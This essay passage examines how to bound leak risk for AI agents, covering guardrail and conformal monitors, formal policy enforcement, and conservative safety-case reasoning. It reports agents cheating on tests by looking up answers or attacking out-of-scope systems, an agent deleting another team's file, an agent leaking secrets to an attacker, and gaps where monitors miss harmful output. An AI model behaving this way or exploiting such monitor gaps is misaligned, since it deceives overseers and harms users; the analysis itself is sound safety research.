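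An average can also hide the most dangerous errors. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studied the separate fields of a tool call, such as a message's recipient and its body. Recipients and other targets made up about 12% of the fields, so an overall violation limit of 1% could still allow violations in about 8% of targets. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the violations that passed made up only 2.9% of fields, but they included every target that an attacker had changed.

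Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field. When they replayed recorded runs, these thresholds reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.7% to zero. But if the filter rejected every call with a flagged field, the share of completed tasks fell from 35.1% to 9.9%. The researchers couldn't certify a separate 1% limit for passwords and other credentials because they had at most 22 calibration examples of these.

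*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to the individual taps and keystrokes of phone agents. Its formula limits the harmful actions that run as a share of all proposed actions, though the paper describes a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. If the filter lets half of the proposed actions run, up to 2% of those that run may be harmful. A limit of 1% per action also allows an average of three harmful actions in a sequence of 300.

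On 150 harmful tasks, the agent handled 80% correctly with CORA, compared with 44% for the unprotected agent AutoGLM. The harm rate with CORA was 4.4%, slightly higher than AutoGLM's 3.6%. The researchers kept these tasks separate from the calibration data and wrote them independently, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the result.

### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* certifies a language model's text instead of its tool calls. A guardrail model, meaning a classifier for unsafe text, checks the answer at the end of each statement. If the score is too poor, the program discards the statement and generates another. The risk of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

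$$R(x,y)=1-G(\text{safe}\mid x,y),$$

where $G$ is the probability that the guardrail assigns to "safe". The program averages this risk over calibration prompts and computes an upper bound with confidence 1−δ. The theorem's wording suggests a bound on each answer, but the proof bounds the average. An average risk of 0.10 may mean that one answer in ten is certainly unsafe.

The tests used two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two public sets of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the models' safety training. With a risk limit of 0.10, the measured risk stayed below it in every configuration tested. An answer took about seven seconds, or under five if the guardrail reused earlier computations. Generating ten answers and picking the safest took more than 40 seconds.

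The certificate bounds only the risk as scored by the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail gives a 98% probability of "safe" to a paragraph copied from a confidential contract. The leak counts as a risk of 0.02, and if every answer contained such a paragraph, the average would still be only 0.02. The guardrail's scores also determine which text is discarded, so harmful text that it wrongly scores as safe gets through and adds little to the measured risk. The paper acknowledges that the certificate depends on the guardrail's quality and may fail if users' requests change. To bound actual leaks, the company would have to measure the guardrail's errors against human labels, as with any other judge.

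### Certainty about a narrower property

A monitor can avoid error rates by enforcing only rules that it can check exactly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each proposed call. One of its rules blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted text and confidential data. Once the agent has read both kinds of material, any later message to an outsider that may depend on them violates the rule, so FORGE doesn't need to recognise a paragraph that the agent has retyped.

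If FORGE intercepts every relevant call and its records are correct, no call that violates the rule can run. This guarantee has no ε or δ, and it holds whatever an attacker writes. In a small test, an agent with only a warning in its prompt sent top-secret data to an attacker in all five trials, while FORGE prevented the leak in every trial.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, adding FORGE to a prompting defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. If the guarantee's conditions held, the remaining attacks succeeded without breaking the rule. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

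The property is narrower than "no confidential information reaches an unauthorised person", because an agent that has read no untrusted text can send a contract to the wrong client without breaking the rule. Palumbo and colleagues leave it to whoever writes the policy to make sure it is correct.

Deterministic checks can also go wrong when a program has to translate ordinary language into rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translates the written instructions that come with an agent's tools into rules, and checks whole sequences of calls against them. On 152 labelled runs, the system caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It can't check what happens inside a script unless the script's actions appear as tool calls.

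*Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study in its collection that compared probabilistic monitoring with hard enforcement on the same tasks. Rahman and colleagues provide a partial comparison by replaying recorded agent runs. Their imitation of a system that blocks whole actions let 1.0% of attacks succeed and completed 22.0% of tasks. Their own filter, which sets a threshold for each type of field, let no attacks succeed but completed only 9.9% of tasks. Allowing a filter some risk therefore doesn't guarantee that it will block less. Because the runs were recorded, the agents could not look for another way to finish a task after a block.

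*RATION* (2026) combines the two approaches. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule, but when a call exceeds a threshold for unusual activity, the monitor only prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. After six such interventions, the threshold is more than 11 times its original value, so this softer check can't support a fixed risk bound.

For the office agent, an exact rule could cover recipients and attachments, so only message text would contribute to ε. The company could remove that risk too by forbidding all messages to outsiders once the agent has opened a confidential file. In the four-state example, that ban would affect one run in ten, including runs where an employee wants to send a client the client's own contract.

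## What can be claimed when the assumptions are in doubt

Exact rules for attachments and statistical bounds for message text both depend on assumptions that may be false. If the company can quantify its doubt about them, it can calculate what bound it can still claim.

### How doubt adds to a bound

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who is willing to say only one thing about a system: with confidence $1-x$, its failure probability is at most $y$. Many distributions of belief fit that statement. In the worst one, the failure probability is exactly $y$ if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability that the next run fails is then at most

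$$(1-x)\,y+x\cdot 1=x+y-xy.$$

Suppose the office agent is certified to leak in at most one run in a million, and the company sees a 1% chance that the assumptions behind the certificate are false. The formula then puts the chance of a leak in a run at no more than 1.0001%. A certificate of one in a billion would still leave that bound at about 1%, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about the assumptions.

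To claim one in 1,000 for the next run, the company needs evidence for a stricter bound and very high confidence in that evidence.

| Bound the evidence supports | Confidence needed in everything behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| The agent can never leak | 99.9% |

A claim of one in 100,000 would require confidence above 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express so much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

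A track record can't easily justify 99.91% confidence either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has worked in all of its $n$ earlier uses. An observer who started with no opinion of the method should put the probability that it works next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If a company's bounds held for ten earlier agents, that probability is 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99.91% would take 1,110 earlier agents, and the formula applies only if the new agent resembles the old ones.

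The same problem affects calculations of very rare catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is the probability of the outcome if the expert's argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong, and if the chance of that is much larger than the calculated probability, the figure is suspect. Their test case is the set of risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to courts, and cites a conference talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. A judge can't learn much from such a number without knowing how likely the reasoning behind it is to be wrong.

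### Whether the worst case is too harsh

A false assumption doesn't have to mean that every run leaks. If the mix of requests changes slightly, the risk might only double. Written out in full, the probability of a leak is

$$P(\text{leak})=(1-x)\,P(\text{leak}\mid\text{assumptions hold})+x\,P(\text{leak}\mid\text{assumptions fail}),$$

and the rule sets the last probability to 1. If the company could show that a failed assumption makes the risk at most 100 times higher, a bound of one in a million with 1% doubt would become about two in a million instead of 1%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this variant but call it "harder to defend". It would be hard to defend for an agent that reads strangers' mail, since an attacker who finds a message that always works raises the risk to 100%.

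The worst-case rule is clearly too harsh when the doubt comes only from the limited number of test runs. After 3,000 safe runs, an assessor who began with a uniform prior (every value of the risk equally likely) is 95% confident that the risk is below one in 1,000. The rule would assume a certain leak in the remaining 5% of cases, making the probability of a leak on the next run about 5%, even though an agent that always leaks would have failed the first test run. Averaging over all the values the risk could still have, the assessor gets 1/3,002. The worst case is more appropriate for doubts that further test runs can't reduce, such as whether the judge recognises a retyped paragraph.

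A second, weaker claim can reduce how much doubt about the main claim adds to the risk bound. Strigini (2025) notes that regulators like to see such backup arguments, although they would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. Suppose file permissions let the agent read confidential material in only one run in ten. Then even an agent that leaks whenever it can would leak in only 10% of runs, so the 1% doubt about the main claim adds 0.1 percentage points to the bound instead of 1.

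The backup helps only at first, as Strigini also notes. An agent that leaks in one run in ten will almost certainly leak at least once in 50 runs, so the overall chance of a leak over those runs is back to about 1%, the same as without the backup.

### A bound tied to a version, a task source and a judge

The company can still publish the result of its test if it includes the conditions in the claim:

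> Version 7 of the office agent completed 3,000 independent runs on requests drawn at random from the ones staff made between July and September. Judge J flagged none of the runs. For requests drawn this way, the probability that J flags a run is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

The evidence is the record of runs, the sampling method and the number of other versions the company tested. A new model, prompt or tool voids the bound, and so does a change in the office that affects leaks. The claim is about what J flags, so turning it into a bound on leaks requires measuring J's sensitivity.

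NIST, the US standards institute, words its results in a similar way. It searched transcripts of agent tests for cheating and had people check every case it reported. It still describes the counts as detections by its current tool "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model", because the tool may have missed some cases.

### A risk that exceeds a limit

Showing that an agent is too dangerous takes fewer assumptions than showing that it is safe. If people have confirmed the failures that a judge found, any failures the judge missed can only make the measured failure rate too low.

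The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching for published answers or attacking systems outside the task. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 tests, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. If the tests were independent, the Clopper-Pearson method gives 95% confidence that GPT-5.4 tries to cheat on at least 11% of such tasks. The institute also found that neither asking the models nor reading their reasoning revealed all the cheating, so the true rate may be higher.

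For the office agent, the claim could be:

> On requests to send a client the latest contract papers, version 7 leaks in at least 11% of runs, with 95% confidence.

If such requests make up at least 1% of the agent's work, its overall risk is at least 0.11%, which is above the limit of one in 1,000 however safely it handles everything else. The company doesn't need to know the rest of the task distribution to establish this. For a single prompt, adding up the probabilities of known harmful outputs can give a lower bound with no sampling error.

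The claim fails if reviewers counted harmless runs as leaks or if the test made leaking easier than it would be in the office, and a revised claim needs a new test.

### Two versions on the same tasks

A company that is replacing version 7 with version 8 may only need to know which one leaks less. It can run both on the same tasks and look at those where only one of them leaked. Suppose version 7 alone leaked on 12 tasks and version 8 alone on two. If the versions were equally likely to leak, each of these 14 tasks would be like a coin toss, and the probability that version 8 would account for two or fewer is

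$$\frac{1+14+91}{2^{14}}\approx0.65\%.$$

The company can then claim:

> On tasks from this set, version 8 is less likely to leak than version 7, according to the same judge.

The tasks can be designed to provoke leaks, so the test needs far fewer of them. The versions must differ on at least five tasks before the result can be significant at the 5% level, and ordinary requests with a leak rate of one in 1,000 would produce such tasks very slowly.

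The result doesn't show how often either version leaks in normal use. It can also mislead if the judge is worse at detecting version 8's leaks, or if version 8 more often recognises that it is in a test. It covers only one kind of failure, so the version that leaks less may be worse in other ways, as Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 showed.

Comparing two versions can also make evidence about the old one usable for the new one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend their cautious method for self-driving cars to new software versions and new environments. An assessor states a belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related, and the method combines that belief with the earlier record. In the simplest case, if the company is 99% confident that version 7 meets its limit and 98% confident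 that version 8 is no worse in the office, it can be at least 97% confident that version 8 meets the limit too. A better result for version 8 on provoked leaks only partly supports the second belief, because version 8 may have new weaknesses on ordinary requests.

### Certainty about a narrow property

The program that checks attachments supports a claim with no ε:

> The mail program never attaches a file labelled confidential to a message addressed to anyone who is not on the list.

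The evidence for the claim is a proof about the mail program and a check that the agent has no other way to send files. The company can upgrade the language model without repeating the proof. Changing the mail program or adding a tool that can share files voids the claim.

Even if we are certain about the property, the proof may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people and proof software make mistakes, and that if a proof is mistaken, the real failure rate could be anywhere from very low to very high. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem, but not the risk that the formal model misrepresents the world.

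Retyped text needs a separate claim, such as a statistical bound on the tool calls that a classifier lets through.

### A forecast for the next period

A company can also make a claim about a limited number of future runs instead of the agent's underlying risk. The forecast that Littlewood and Strigini derived for hours without a failure also has an exact form for separate runs. With a uniform prior, the probability that $n$ runs are all safe is

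$$\int_0^1(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The probability that the first $n+m$ runs are all safe is $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next $m$ runs are safe, given that the first $n$ were:

$$P(\text{next }m\text{ safe}\mid n\text{ safe})=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

For $m=n$ this is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, which is slightly more than one half however long the test was.

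The forecast is better if the assessor has good reasons to expect a low risk. Salako and Muhammad show how to find the lowest forecast that is consistent with a few stated beliefs. The table applies their method to an assessor who was 90% confident before the test that the agent's risk is at most one in 10,000. All the figures are calculated after 3,000 safe runs.

| Next runs | Chance that all are safe, uniform prior | Lowest chance, 90% confident of 1 in 10,000 |
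|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| 3,000 | 50.0% | 72% |

If the agent handles 300 requests a week, the company could claim:

> If next week's requests and mail resemble those in the test, version 7 has about a 91% chance of completing the week without a leak.

An assessor with a stronger prior belief that a system is safe can justify a longer forecast. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, or very few. After $n$ hours without a failure, that assessor can expect about $10n$ more hours without one. If the 95% refers to having no faults at all, the worst-case probability of getting through those $10n$ hours without a failure is about 96%. That initial confidence might be reasonable for the attachment program, but not for a language model.

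All these forecasts assume independent runs. If the assessor suspects that the test runs influenced one another, the forecast has to be lower.

Releasing the agent a week at a time lets the company stop after the first leak instead of discovering several at the end, but it doesn't make a leak less likely. With a uniform prior, the chance of getting through ten weeks of 300 runs each without a leak is still about one half. The company can stop early only if it detects the leak, and a week in which nobody checked the messages adds no evidence about whether the agent leaks.

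### Joining the claims in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety cases are common in fields such as nuclear power and defence. For the office agent, the main claim might be that fewer than one run in 1,000 will leak between October and December. The case would divide this claim into smaller ones about attachments and message text, and give the evidence and assumptions for each.

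When two bounds are combined, both the risks and the doubts add up. Suppose the proof about attachments rules out leaks, with 0.5% doubt about its assumptions, and the bound for message text is 0.05%, with 2% doubt. The combined bound is 0.05%, but the doubt could be as high as 2.5%. Under the worst-case rule, the risk on the next run is about 2.5%. If permissions limit access to one run in ten, the risk falls to about 0.3%. The case still doesn't support the main claim, and more test runs would barely help because nearly all of the risk comes from the doubts. The company would do better to check the judge or give the agent access to fewer files.

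Two separate arguments for the same claim can also reduce the doubt, but if both rely on the same judge, one flaw in the judge may undermine both. Bloomfield and colleagues call the interaction between such arguments subtle and say it needs further research.

The company also has to notice when an assumption stops being true. A list for the office agent could start like this:

| Assumption | How the company checks it | What happens if it fails |
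|---|---|---|
| Requests and mail resemble those in the test | Compare the share of each type every week | Withdraw the statistical bound and draw new test tasks |
| Files leave only through the checked program | Scan tools and permissions every day | Stop the agent until the other route is closed |
| The judge catches most retyped text | Plant new examples every month | Recalculate the bound with the lower sensitivity |
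| The model, prompt and tools are unchanged | Record their versions for every run | Test the new version before relying on it |

Such checks matter for agents because a new model or prompt may arrive within weeks, but there is little research on keeping evidence current. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) reviewed 262 papers about validating agents and similar systems. The largest group, 105 papers, was about behaviour, while only 14 dealt with whether results stay valid over time. The review recommends monitoring agents after deployment and refreshing the evidence.

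Medical devices already have rules of this kind. EU law requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make to an AI-enabled device and how it will test them. An office agent's safety case could include a similar plan, which might state, for instance, that a new prompt requires 3,000 new runs but does not invalidate the proof about attachments.

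### Numbers in current practice

Most published assessments of frontier models describe what a model can do or how it behaved in a test, and don't bound the harm from its use. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) organises its assessment of biological and cybersecurity risks around two levels of capability, High and Critical, neither of which gives the probability that someone will be harmed.

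*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses five risks, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until its risks are reduced. A developer can use the zones to decide what to do with a model, but the zones have no ε or δ.

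The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a probability. Signatories that develop the most capable models must estimate how likely and how severe harm would be. They can give these estimates in numbers or in words, so they can comply without publishing anything like a risk bound.

Independent testers publish rates of cheating by agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file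 that another team was still using.

The cheating rates give a sense of scale, although cheating is not the same as leaking. Even the lowest rate is eight times the office agent's limit of one in 1,000. The differences between models are large enough to guide a buyer, but the individual rates are imprecise. Faisal reports a measured rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Because agents repeated each variant of a scenario five times, we can count each scenario as one trial. A model that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios would then still have an upper bound of 11% on the share of such scenarios in which it cheats.

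Interpreting a rate also requires knowing its unit. In Gray Swan's public attack competition in November, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. An attacker who kept trying would have a much higher chance of succeeding at least once.

### Whether rough numbers help

Littlewood and Strigini argue that software should have a numerical reliability requirement wherever engineers treat other risks numerically. If a factory's risk analysis assumes that a computer fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and nobody can support that figure, then the result for the whole factory is unsupported too. They think engineers should at least work out how much the overall risk changes if the computer's figure is wrong.

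The aviation certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because the available methods did not give results that deserved enough confidence. It relies instead on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini object that these provide far less assurance than is needed, though they acknowledge the argument that a requirement nobody can verify is mainly useful in later lawsuits.

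Expert estimates can be rough even when the experts are confident. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 specialists to judge a safety system from the same information. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 1%, but the average failure probability implied by their answers was about 1%, because they allowed a small chance that the system was much worse. Reporting only their most likely value would have hidden that possibility.

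Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty concerns what assessors know (*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*). Assessors have to supply the doubt $x$, and two honest assessors may disagree about it by a factor of ten. This doesn't matter for some decisions. If they put the doubt about the office agent's certificate at 0.5% and 5%, both figures are far larger than one in a million, so the company should work on the assumptions first. But if the company has to decide whether the agent meets a limit of 1%, the two figures lead to opposite answers, and publishing only one would overstate how precisely the doubt is known.

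British nuclear regulators dealt with doubtful assumptions by limiting what a safety analysis could claim. Under the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, an analysis could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. For the Sizewell B reactor, assessors raised the claimed failure rate tenfold because they had doubts about how the software had been developed. A company could set a similar limit for its office agent, for instance by never assuming a leak rate below one in 1,000 for anything that depends on the language model's behaviour. To reach a lower risk, the company would have to rely on permissions and the attachment program.
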